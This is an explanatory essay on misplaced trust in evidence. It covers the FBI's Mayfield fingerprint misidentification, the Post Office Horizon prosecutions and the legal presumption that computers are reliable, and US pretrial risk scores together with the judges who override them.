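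The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General reconstructed what followed in its *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*. Green declared a match on March 19 and soon afterwards charted 15 points on which the two prints agreed. John Massey, a retired FBI examiner working on contract, verified the match. Michael Wieners, the head of the unit, reviewed it and agreed.

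The Spanish police provided an outside check on April 13, more than three weeks before the arrest, when they reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI laboratory told the bureau's counterterrorism division that it was "absolutely confident" in the match, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed. Other FBI offices and the prosecutors insisted on a meeting in Madrid. Wieners went to explain the FBI's position and did not expect the Spanish to present theirs. Afterwards, according to a prosecutor's notes, he attributed their doubts to a lower level of expertise. The inspector general blamed the laboratory's overconfidence in "the skill and superiority of its examiners".

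In its affidavit, the FBI called the match a "100% identification". After the arrest, the court appointed Kenneth Moses, an independent examiner whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected. *More Than Zero*, by the criminologist Simon Cole, quotes Moses's testimony that the comparison was "quite difficult" but that the print came from Mayfield's left index finger. The Spanish police attributed the print to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian living in Spain. Mayfield was released after about two weeks in custody, and the FBI withdrew the identification and apologized.

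Mayfield, a Muslim, argued in a lawsuit that his religion had influenced the FBI. The inspector general found that the laboratory's examiners didn't know his religion when they declared the match, but found it harder to say whether it later made them slower to reconsider.

### Seeing the suspect's finger in the print

The examiners were unlucky that Mayfield's print was so similar to Daoud's. Ten of Green's 15 points were also present on Daoud's finger, in roughly the same positions and with the same number of ridges between them. The inspector general found no earlier report of more than eight or nine points of agreement between different fingers. Moses said that he had never seen or read of two people sharing eight, and that many American laboratories were comfortable making an identification with eight.

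But the other five points did not exist on Daoud's finger. Green had marked none of them before the search, and the inspector general's experts found little or nothing in the latent print to suggest them. Once the real similarities had persuaded Green that the print might be Mayfield's, he began to see more features of Mayfield's finger in its blurred parts.

The search recorded the seven points Green had marked on the latent print before he knew about Mayfield. After looking at Mayfield's prints, he changed the type or position of five of them, and each change made the point fit Mayfield's print better. Daoud's prints later showed that Green's original marking had been right for four of the five. The inspector general called these changes circular reasoning. Green used Mayfield's print to interpret the latent print, then counted that interpretation as evidence that Mayfield had left it.

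The finest details misled the examiners even more. Wieners found one pair of tiny dots "very persuasive". The dots appeared on the rolled print in Mayfield's military record, but not on a flat impression of the same finger taken the same day. None of the fine details the FBI cited corresponded to anything on Daoud's finger. Green and Wieners also noticed several differences between the prints and found an explanation for each. The rule that one unexplained difference excludes a match gave Mayfield little protection, because an explanation only had to seem plausible to the examiners, even though they had to be certain of the match itself.

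### Why four opinions were not four checks

Before looking at the prints, Massey knew that Green had declared a match. Wieners also knew, and he admitted that his respect for the other two had biased him and that he had not done a full examination. The FBI convened a panel of outside experts, which concluded that knowledge of Green's answer had tainted both reviews.

The inspector general was more cautious about Massey. Witnesses described him as thorough and independent-minded, and he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies. The inspector general also gave weight to Moses's agreement, since Moses faced no pressure from FBI colleagues. But Moses's check was not independent, because he too knew the FBI's conclusion. He later recalled the moment when his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification".

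In the thousands of identifications his unit had made since he took charge in 2001, Wieners had never had to settle a dispute between an examiner and a verifier. That record is unlikely if verifiers check independently, because examiners don't always agree even with themselves. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012), 72 examiners re-examined pairs of prints they had judged about seven months before. They repeated only 89.1% of their identifications, and most of the changed answers became "inconclusive". At that rate, re-examining a thousand identifications would change more than a hundred of them. Casework may include more easy prints than the experiment did, and colleagues may settle some doubts before they become formal disputes, but the complete absence of disputes suggests that verification had become a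 formality.

### How a large database produces look-alikes

The computer search made a false match more likely by working as designed. It looks for the fingerprints that most resemble the latent print, and those are also the ones an examiner is most likely to mistake for a match.

Suppose that one finger in a billion resembles a particular smudged print closely enough to mislead an expert. If detectives arrest one innocent suspect, the chance that he has such a finger is one in 100 million. A database of 47 million people contains about 470 million fingers, so the chance that it holds at least one look-alike is about 37%. If it does, the computer would put the look-alike at or near the top of its list. If the person who left the print isn't in the database, the examiner will see no better candidate.

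The one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for prints like the one from Madrid. But whenever close resemblances are this rare, searching millions of people multiplies the risk of finding one by chance by millions. The examiners had probably learned to trust eight or ten matching points largely from comparisons with suspects whom detectives had found in other ways. This distribution shift made their experience a poor guide to candidates whom a computer had chosen because their prints looked similar.

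Kenneth Smith, a postal-service examiner, told the inspector general that he had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on the certification board of the examiners' professional association. All but one involved a candidate from a computer search. An error rate can't be calculated without knowing how many correct identifications came from such searches, but his account suggests that the danger extended well beyond the Mayfield case.

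### What the error rate turned out to be

After Mayfield's wrongful arrest, an FBI committee recommended measuring examiners' accuracy directly. The National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* explains that a "black box" study gives examiners prints whose source the researchers know and scores only their answers. The FBI and Noblis, a scientific nonprofit, published the first large one in 2011, about a century after courts began to accept fingerprint evidence. They showed 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a pool of 744. Examiners wrongly declared a match on 0.1% of pairs from different fingers (the false positive rate) and wrongly ruled out a match on 7.5% of pairs from the same finger (the false negative rate). Five of the 169 examiners made a false match, while 85% wrongly ruled out at least one true source.

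In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) used the same results to describe the risk less favourably. It left out pairs on which examiners reached no conclusion, since juries never hear about those, and counted six false matches in 3,628 decisions, or one in 604. The 95% upper bound, the same kind of limit that the 3/n rule gives for a record without errors, was one in 306. In another study, of 109 examiners, the bound was one in 18. Clerical mistakes may have caused most of the false matches in that study, and without them the bound falls to one in 73. PCAST concluded that the method was valid but that its false positive rate was "likely to be higher than expected by many jurors". The figures of one in 306 and one in 18 are pessimistic limits, though people often quote them as the error rates themselves, as a defence lawyer did in a recent New Jersey case.

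The Justice Department said it would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit. In a longer reply in 2021, it rejected the view that only black-box studies can establish error rates, and argued that no single rate applies to every laboratory, examiner and case. The last point is correct, but it doesn't help a court that has no error rate for the examiner who is testifying. The average error rate of examiners who volunteered for studies is weak evidence about that examiner, but it is better than assuming a rate of zero.

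Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested whether larger databases had made false matches more common. They gave 156 examiners pairs of prints found by searching the FBI's newer and larger system, which can turn up closer look-alikes. Examiners wrongly declared a match on 0.2% of the pairs from different fingers, and one participant made most of these errors. The researchers found no evidence of an increase. The *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022* reports a similar study of palm prints.

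| Study | Examiners | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI and Noblis (2011) | 169 | 0.1% | 7.5% |
| The other study that PCAST used | 109 | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| Palm prints | 226 | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Hicklin and colleagues | 156 | 0.2% | 4.2% |

The studies treat undecided answers differently, so these figures are only roughly comparable. In all of them, though, examiners wrongly ruled out the true source much more often than they matched a print to the wrong person. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, found the same imbalance when examiners searched a database for test prints. The examiners made no false matches, but reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database.

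The rates are averages over easy and hard pairs, and very close look-alikes are much harder to tell apart. In 2021, Jonathan Koehler and Shiquan Liu reported on a proficiency test that included two such pairs and was taken by 125 fingerprint agencies. Of the answers they counted, 17 of 107 were false matches on one pair (15.9%) and 27 of 96 on the other (28.1%). Those figures are probably a better guide to a case like Mayfield's than 0.1% or 0.2%.

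The chance that a reported match is wrong differs from the false positive rate because it also depends on how many of the pairs come from different fingers. In *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, To and Cuellar (2026) report that 11,394 of the answers in the 2025 study concerned different fingers and 2,830 concerned the same finger. Examiners therefore made about 23 false matches and 1,770 correct ones, so about 1.3% of their matches were wrong. If only one pair in a hundred had come from the same finger, about a quarter of the matches would have been wrong at the same error rates.

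### What changed afterwards

The FBI first described the Mayfield mistake in some internal briefings as "human error". The inspector general's separate *Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses to the Fingerprint Misidentification* found a wider problem. The examiners had not broken any specific provisions of the written standards, which were 11 pages long, much of them repetitive. The standards did not address circular reasoning or require examiners to record the differences they saw between prints.

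The FBI laboratory agreed to document its work much more fully. The inspector general wanted examiners to record what they see in the latent print before they look at a suspect's print, so that they can't later mistake features of the suspect's print for ones they first saw in the latent. When another laboratory disagrees, the inspector general recommended, the FBI should find out why and assign new examiners to start again. These measures would have addressed two of the worst failures in the Mayfield case, but they take time, and the inspector general warned that the laboratory would need more staff or fewer cases.

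The FBI also introduced blind verification, in which the second examiner doesn't know the first one's answer, mainly for cases that depend on a single print. The experiments support blind verification. In the 2011 study, a second participant judging the same pair independently would have caught every false match, and no two examiners in the study by Hicklin and colleagues made the same false match. Blind verification is weaker against a look-alike as close as Mayfield's, which might fool two examiners independently. It also helps less with wrongful exclusions. In the 2025 study, a second examiner repeated 15% of them.

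In 2018 the Justice Department told its examiners to stop claiming a zero error rate or saying that a print could not have come from anyone else. It also barred them from citing the number of comparisons they had made in their careers as a measure of their accuracy. This rule is sensible because an examiner who never learns which answers were wrong can make thousands of comparisons without building a track record.

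The wording an examiner uses to report a fingerprint match may have little effect on jurors. In experiments that the law professors Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell published in 2013, people gave a match about the same weight whether the examiner described it simply or claimed near certainty. They gave it less weight when the examiner admitted that he might be wrong, although an explanation of his method reduced that effect. Jurors can therefore take possible error into account, but only if they are told about it.

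Some courts still treated long use as proof of reliability. In New Jersey, a jury convicted French Lee of two burglaries after a database search and an examiner linked him to five prints, the only evidence connecting him to the crimes. The trial judge had refused to exclude the evidence, without a hearing on its reliability, partly because New Jersey courts had accepted fingerprints for over a century. The New Jersey Appellate Division reversed the convictions in 2025. The state appealed, and Caroccia (2026) argued in *State's Combined Response to Amicus Briefs* that a hearing was neither required nor warranted.

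In *State v. French G. Lee*, Chief Justice Stuart Rabner (2026) wrote for a unanimous New Jersey Supreme Court that the judge should have held a hearing on the reliability of the fingerprint evidence. The examiner had found between 18 and 34 matching points on each print, so he may well have been right about Lee, but the court took no view on that. It left the convictions in place for the time being. In June 2026 the court recalled a retired judge, Carmen Messano, to hear the evidence on reliability. His appointment runs until March 2027 unless the court changes it. He must advise whether the fingerprint evidence meets the state's standard and, if it does, what limits courts should place on it and whether judges should instruct juries differently.

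## Computer evidence in English courts and the Post Office prosecutions

Courts trusted fingerprint examiners partly because examiners had been testifying for a century. Horizon, the accounting system that the Post Office rolled out to its branches from 1999, had no such history. It recorded transactions at the counter and calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, rather than making forecasts. If a branch held less, the Post Office treated the difference as a debt owed by the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch, and often as evidence of theft. Between 1999 and 2015, UK prosecutors won more than 900 convictions in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office brought most of the cases. The criminal courts never examined how often those figures were wrong, because English law presumed that computers work.

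### From proof to presumption

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had previously required the opposite. To use a computer-produced document as evidence, a party had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the document's contents.

In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked for views on section 69. The Post Office replied that the rule was too strict and hampered prosecutions. Two years later the Commission recommended repeal, for respectable reasons. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by people entering wrong data, which section 69 did little to prevent. It also thought that as systems grew more complex, fewer witnesses could honestly certify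 that a system had been working.

Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Since 2000, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), courts have applied a common-law (judge-made) presumption that the computer was working correctly at the time. A defendant can rebut it by showing that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was.

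Judges had long made the same assumption about mechanical instruments such as watches and speedometers. But people can see when a watch has stopped, whereas software can handle millions of transactions correctly, fail on an unusual combination of events, and then print a wrong figure that looks like any other. In 2015 a Post Office worker in Dalmellington, Scotland, entered a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch appeared to be missing £24,000 that it had never received. Fujitsu, the company that ran Horizon, found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over five years.

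The general reliability of computers is also a poor guide to whether they were right in the cases that reach court. Suppose a system keeps monthly accounts for 12,000 branches, is right 99.9% of the time, and otherwise shows a shortfall that doesn't exist. That makes 144 false shortfalls a year, compared with about 55 convictions a year from the actual prosecutions. If thefts cause another 144 shortfalls, then a shortfall is as likely to be a computer error as a theft, even though the system is almost always right. These error and theft rates are invented, but a court needed some estimate of the real ones before treating a shortfall as strong evidence of a crime.

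### Why defendants could not show a fault

A subpostmaster who suspected Horizon would have found it hard to show even that the computer "may not" have been working, because she had no independent accounts to compare with it. The reports she could print came from Horizon itself. If she rang the helpline, she might be told that nobody else was having this problem, and so not know to look for other cases like hers.

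A subpostmaster had to close her accounts at the end of each period to keep trading. From 2005 Horizon no longer let her set a disputed sum aside, so she had to either accept the debt or declare that she held cash that wasn't there. Some subpostmasters made the false declaration while they looked for the mistake, which gave the Post Office grounds to charge them with false accounting even if no money had gone missing.

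The shortfall didn't count as evidence of a fault, because theft would explain it too. Fujitsu had better evidence, including incident reports, detailed transaction data and a list of software problems called the Known Error Log. The defendant's lawyers had to request these records from the prosecutor, which was usually the Post Office. The Post Office was also the supposed victim, the investigator and Fujitsu's customer. It could dismiss a general request as a fishing expedition, so the lawyers needed to say which fault they suspected, which they couldn't know without the records.

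Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, got further than most defendants in challenging Horizon. Her lawyers hired a computer expert and asked repeatedly for Horizon data, but they never got the error records they needed. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. In 2010 a jury convicted Misra of stealing more than £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. A Post Office lawyer then told colleagues he hoped the verdict would stop other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". Such convictions gave Horizon a track record of sorts, but they depended on assuming it was right.

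Many other defendants pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft, so no jury heard about Horizon in their cases. Some judges were also unwilling to hear that the computer might be wrong. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, described one such case in a debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026). June Tooby, who had used an earlier Post Office program called Capture, defended herself in court and explained why she thought the computer was wrong. According to Beamish, the judge rejected the idea without considering it.

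### What Horizon's record turned out to be

A court finally examined Horizon in detail after 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. The Post Office's lawyers first questioned whether the Known Error Log existed and later called it a red herring. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software defects had caused false shortfalls on many occasions, and he likened the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He found that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust" and that its successor was only slightly better until an upgrade in 2017. Fujitsu staff could also change branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

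In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's faults properly or disclose them. Hundreds of people had still not appealed, so Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Scottish Parliament passed a similar act. The British legislation left out cases brought by the Department for Work and Pensions, which prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

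Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of the public inquiry's final report in July 2025. It deals mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation, and lists 13 people who may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Williams found that senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He deferred the question of blame to a later volume.

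The FBI's examiners sincerely believed they had identified Brandon Mayfield, whereas some people at the Post Office had good reason to doubt Horizon and kept quiet. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had known about bugs and had not mentioned them in his evidence. Convicted subpostmasters didn't learn of this advice until 2020. Complacency may explain why the courts trusted Horizon, but the presumption did the most damage because it favoured a prosecutor that was withholding the evidence needed to rebut it.

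### The case for keeping a presumption

Governments of both main parties have defended the presumption because of the burden that removing it would place on the courts. In February 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Baroness Levitt, the justice minister, accepted that the presumption can be "an enormous obstacle for defendants", but said the amendment could bring the criminal courts "to a standstill". Her examples of everyday computer evidence included text messages, medical records, driver-licensing printouts and police records of convictions (Parallel Parliament, *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, 2026). Under section 69 a prosecutor would need to prove that the machine behind each document was working properly, even if everyone agreed that the document was accurate.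 Trials would take longer, and a guilty person might go free because a certificate was missing.

Earlier in the same debate, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, answered previous ministers who had made much the same argument. She said, in effect, that if computer evidence is everywhere, the law can't leave it beyond challenge. In Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has campaigned alongside Beamish, later cites a letter from Levitt explaining that France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, that Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and that India has a strict statutory process for authenticating such evidence. Courts in those countries still function, which weakens the prediction of a standstill, but the comparison doesn't show how strictly they apply their rules in routine cases.

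A better argument against restoring section 69 is that it might not have saved the subpostmasters. In 1993, in *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords ruled that a store detective with no computing expertise could testify that a shop's tills were working properly. Fujitsu could have supplied a better-qualified witness. Years after the repeal, its employees were still signing statements that the system had been "operating properly", in words borrowed from section 69. Section 69 was still in force when Capture was introduced in the 1990s, and the government has agreed to compensate people harmed by Capture's errors. Beamish told the Lords in March 2026 that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal.

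### Disclosing known bugs

A group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a two-stage middle course in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Ladkin and colleagues, 2021). First, the party relying on computer evidence hands over records that a well-run system should already have, such as its known bugs, reports of past failures, and details of how its operator controls changes and access. Second, if the records are missing or reveal a problem that could have affected the evidence, that party must prove that the evidence is reliable.

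This would have given Misra's lawyers the list of faults without requiring them to name one first. It should also cost much less than proving every computer sound, because Fujitsu already kept a Known Error Log and much of the same material could have been reused in hundreds of trials.

The proposal has weaknesses. A list of known bugs leaves out the unknown ones, and a company that expects to hand over its list may record fewer bugs. Large programs have many bugs that are irrelevant to any particular case, so legal aid would have to pay for experts to help defendants find the ones that matter. A new duty also wouldn't stop a prosecutor from hiding documents, since the Post Office was already obliged to disclose material that helped the defence. But a specific list makes an omission easier to spot than a general duty to disclose whatever the prosecutor considers relevant, and a prosecutor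 who failed to produce the records would lose the benefit of the presumption.

Any reform also has to define computer evidence. In a consultation that ran from January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice suggested including evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector, and excluding material that a device merely captures, such as photographs and text messages. It classed breathalyser readings as captured material, although a breathalyser calculates an alcohol level from a sensor's signal. Excluding them is easier to justify because the Home Office has breathalysers tested before it approves them for police use.

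PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in policing and the courts, responded that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date. The police now use AI systems with probabilistic outputs, including some that identify suspects from biometric data. The project proposed a hierarchy from rule-based, regulated systems to complex AI. Both rules leave a gap because they address only whether the machine was working properly. A face-recognition program that wrongly matches one person in a thousand may be working as its designers intended, so a court also needs to know its error rate.

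### The law in late 2026

After the February debate, Baroness Chakrabarti, the Labour peer who had proposed restoring section 69, put forward a narrower amendment. It would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. This largely answered Levitt's worry about text messages, since most would go unchallenged. But judges would still have decided which challenges were reasonable, and a judge like the one Tooby faced might have rejected her challenge.

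Levitt preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment on 10 March. Arbuthnot accepted that this might be the right route, but said it left in place "the absurdity" of treating computer evidence as reliable when it often isn't. The bill received Royal Assent on 29 April without abolishing the presumption.

Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. It approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers who had taken part in the debate (*1 May 2026 minutes*, 2026). According to the committee's agenda, the draft encourages compliance with existing legal conditions for admitting evidence. In June the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible,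 because that is a matter for the common law (*12 June 2026 minutes*, 2026). The same limit would probably prevent it from abolishing the presumption about computers.

The next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October and did not change the rules on computer evidence. The presumption therefore remains in force after both the new act and the new rules, so a defendant still needs some evidence of a fault before the prosecution has to prove that the computer worked.

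## Pretrial risk scores and the judges who override them

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides within a few days whether the defendant can go home before trial, and whether they must first pay a deposit called cash bail. Many courts give the judge a computer-generated risk score. Judges often go against the score's recommendation, unlike the courts in the Horizon cases, which presumed that the computer was right.

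### How a one-in-five chance becomes "high risk"

Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Imai, Shin and colleagues explain in *Triage Score* (2026) that its inputs are the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It does not use race or gender. The designers used past cases to set the points for each input. For the risk of a new arrest, a defendant gets two points for being under 23, three for having another charge pending, one for a past misdemeanour conviction, and so on up to 13. A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one recently missed court date has seven points, which the PSA reports as 5 on a scale from 1 to 6. The PSA also has a six-point scale for the risk of missing court and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Each jurisdiction uses its own rules to turn these results into a recommendation, such as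 release or cash bail.

The American Constitution Society (2018) describes other tools that work in much the same way, calling a person "high risk" if their points exceed a cutoff. The label means that the person is riskier than other defendants, not that they are likely to commit a new crime. Suppose that 20% of released defendants above the cutoff face a new charge before trial, compared with 6% of those below it. Those above the cutoff are more than three times as likely to be charged, but four out of five of them are not.

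Real figures can be similar. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, 76% of the higher-risk defendants whom Kentucky released in 2018 were not charged with a new crime before trial. The defendants whom judges kept in jail might have been charged more often if released, so the rate for the whole category is uncertain. But if the risk is 20%, a court has to detain five people to prevent one from being charged again. Whether that is worth doing depends on how much harm detention causes and how serious the crimes are, and a judge who sees only "high risk" may not realize there is a choice to make.

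### The warnings in *State v. Loomis*

Some courts also use risk scores after conviction. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the judge had mentioned his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, when ruling out probation. The company that made COMPAS treated its formula as a trade secret, so Loomis could check the answers that went into his score but not how the program weighed them.

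In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS but limited how they could use it. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. They must also give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score has to warn the judge that:

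- the company has kept its method secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring as populations change;
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing.

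These warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but don't indicate how much to doubt it. The judge would benefit more from knowing how many out of 100 similar offenders with that score had committed new crimes. The opinion cites a summary of studies that put COMPAS's predictive validity between 0.50 and 0.73. On the AUC scale, 0.50 is no better than chance, so judges who override such scores are overriding a predictor that is far from perfect.

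The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge later said it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. That may be true, since Loomis had a long criminal history. But such recollections can be unreliable, as they were for the pilots who "remembered" warning signs that had never appeared, and a rule that depends on them is hard to enforce.

### What judges did with the scores

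In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions and to give a reason if they wanted to require cash from low- or moderate-risk defendants. The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released rose only slightly, and over time the judges went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new arrests also rose a little.

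Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cutoff for recommending an alternative to prison or jail, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who barely qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced judges, but they followed it for fewer than half of the offenders who qualified. The overall incarceration rate didn't change, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

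Virginia's judges departed from the scores most consistently when the offender was young. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young people get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less blameworthy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that the scores raised young offenders' chance of incarceration by four percentage points relative to older offenders, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may accept that the risk is high and still think prison would be unjust, so the override is not necessarily a mistake.

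Three studies of bail decisions show how often judges depart from recommendations they have seen. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a large mid-Atlantic city. The other two studies are randomized trials of the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and Imai and colleagues report the trial that covered four Utah counties.

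| Place | Judge stricter than a lenient recommendation | Judge more lenient than a strict one | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic city | 12% | more than half | 18% |
| Dane County | 11% | 48% | 24% |
| Utah | 72% | 16% | 52% |

Judges in Dane County mostly overrode the PSA to be more lenient, while judges in Utah mostly overrode it to be stricter. The PSA calculates scores the same way everywhere, but each place has its own bail customs and its own rules for turning scores into recommendations. Judges in Harris County, Texas, also overrode recommendations to be stricter. According to *Judging Risk*, a federal judge found that they had departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

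These figures don't measure how much influence a score has, because a judge who agrees with a recommendation may have made the same decision without it. The two trials solved this problem by showing judges the PSA in a random half of cases. In Dane County, the judge's decisions matched the PSA about 70% of the time when the judge couldn't see it, and seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. In Utah, agreement rose from about 42% to 48%. Seeing the score therefore changed roughly one decision in seventeen in both places.

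### Whether the overrides were mistakes

It is hard to tell whether an override was right. If a judge jails someone with a low risk score, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released. A strict judge will also see fewer new crimes than a lenient one simply because she releases fewer people.

Angelova and colleagues dealt with the second problem by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. They could estimate the missing outcomes because the city assigned cases to judges almost at random. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 14% of those released miss court or get arrested again, and judges who release 90% see 15%. Extending the line suggests the figure would be about 16% if every low-scoring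 defendant went free.

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a rate of missed court dates and new arrests 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than the algorithm's would have. Nine out of ten judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Overriding an accurate score can therefore do harm, because some people the judge releases commit crimes that following the score would have helped prevent, while safer people wait in jail.

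One in ten judges beat the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as other judges and for apparently similar defendants, but made better use of facts the score leaves out. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and court records show that they put too much weight on details such as an out-of-state address. The two groups had similar years of experience, so a court could not have identified the better judges by seniority.

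The pursuit of other goals, which led Virginia's judges to spare young defendants, is a less convincing defense here, because the city's law told bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent crimes, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so they had little chance to learn much about the defendant. Judges who hold longer hearings might add more.

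The Dane County trial seems to support the judges. On interim data from 1,891 cases, seeing the PSA did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, and following the PSA automatically would have been less accurate than letting the judge decide. Random assignment let researchers estimate the effect of seeing the score despite the missing outcomes, because both halves of the trial contained about the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. If the judge released three more such people per hundred in one half than in the other, the judge must also have demanded cash from three fewer of them.

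The two findings conflict less than they appear to. The PSA recommended cash bail in more than a third of the Dane County cases, while the judge, without seeing the PSA, required cash in only a quarter. Police later arrested only 5% of the defendants for a violent crime, so any rule that requires cash from a third of them will look inaccurate as a prediction of violence. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations with the county's cutoff, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested how well the score ranks people. A tool can rank defendants better than a judge and still give bad advice if officials set its cutoff too low. The Dane County results may also depend on the individual judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the original analysis covered only one judge.

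In Utah, judges required cash bail from most of the people whom the PSA would have released without it. In cases where the judge hadn't seen the score, police rearrested 14.0% of these defendants within two years, compared with 9.8% of those whom both the judge and the PSA favoured releasing. The judges may have noticed something the score missed, but 86% of the first group were not rearrested. Some of them may have been in jail for part of that time, which would have lowered their rearrest rate.

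Imai and colleagues also identify a limit of risk scores that greater accuracy would not remove. A risk score estimates what will happen if the court releases someone without bail, but not how much bail would help. Suppose two defendants each have a 20% risk, and bail would cut the first defendant's risk to 5% but leave the second's at 20%. A judge could be right to treat them differently even though their scores are the same. Whether showing judges the PSA improved Utah's decisions depends on how one weighs the harm of bail against the harm of new crimes. The more harm one thinks bail does, the better the PSA looks, because it led judges to require cash bail less often.

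RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* gives a further reason to doubt strict overrides. Judges who usually followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. The defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate, so the extra detentions apparently did not improve safety.

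### Errors that people see and errors they don't

Bail judges differ from the fingerprint verifiers and the students in the cockpit experiments in several ways that might explain why they override risk scores so often. They hear about some of the predictor's failures, they have authority of their own, the public blames them for bad releases, and they often have information that the score leaves out. No experiment has varied all of these factors while holding everything else fixed, so the explanation is tentative, but there is some evidence for each part.

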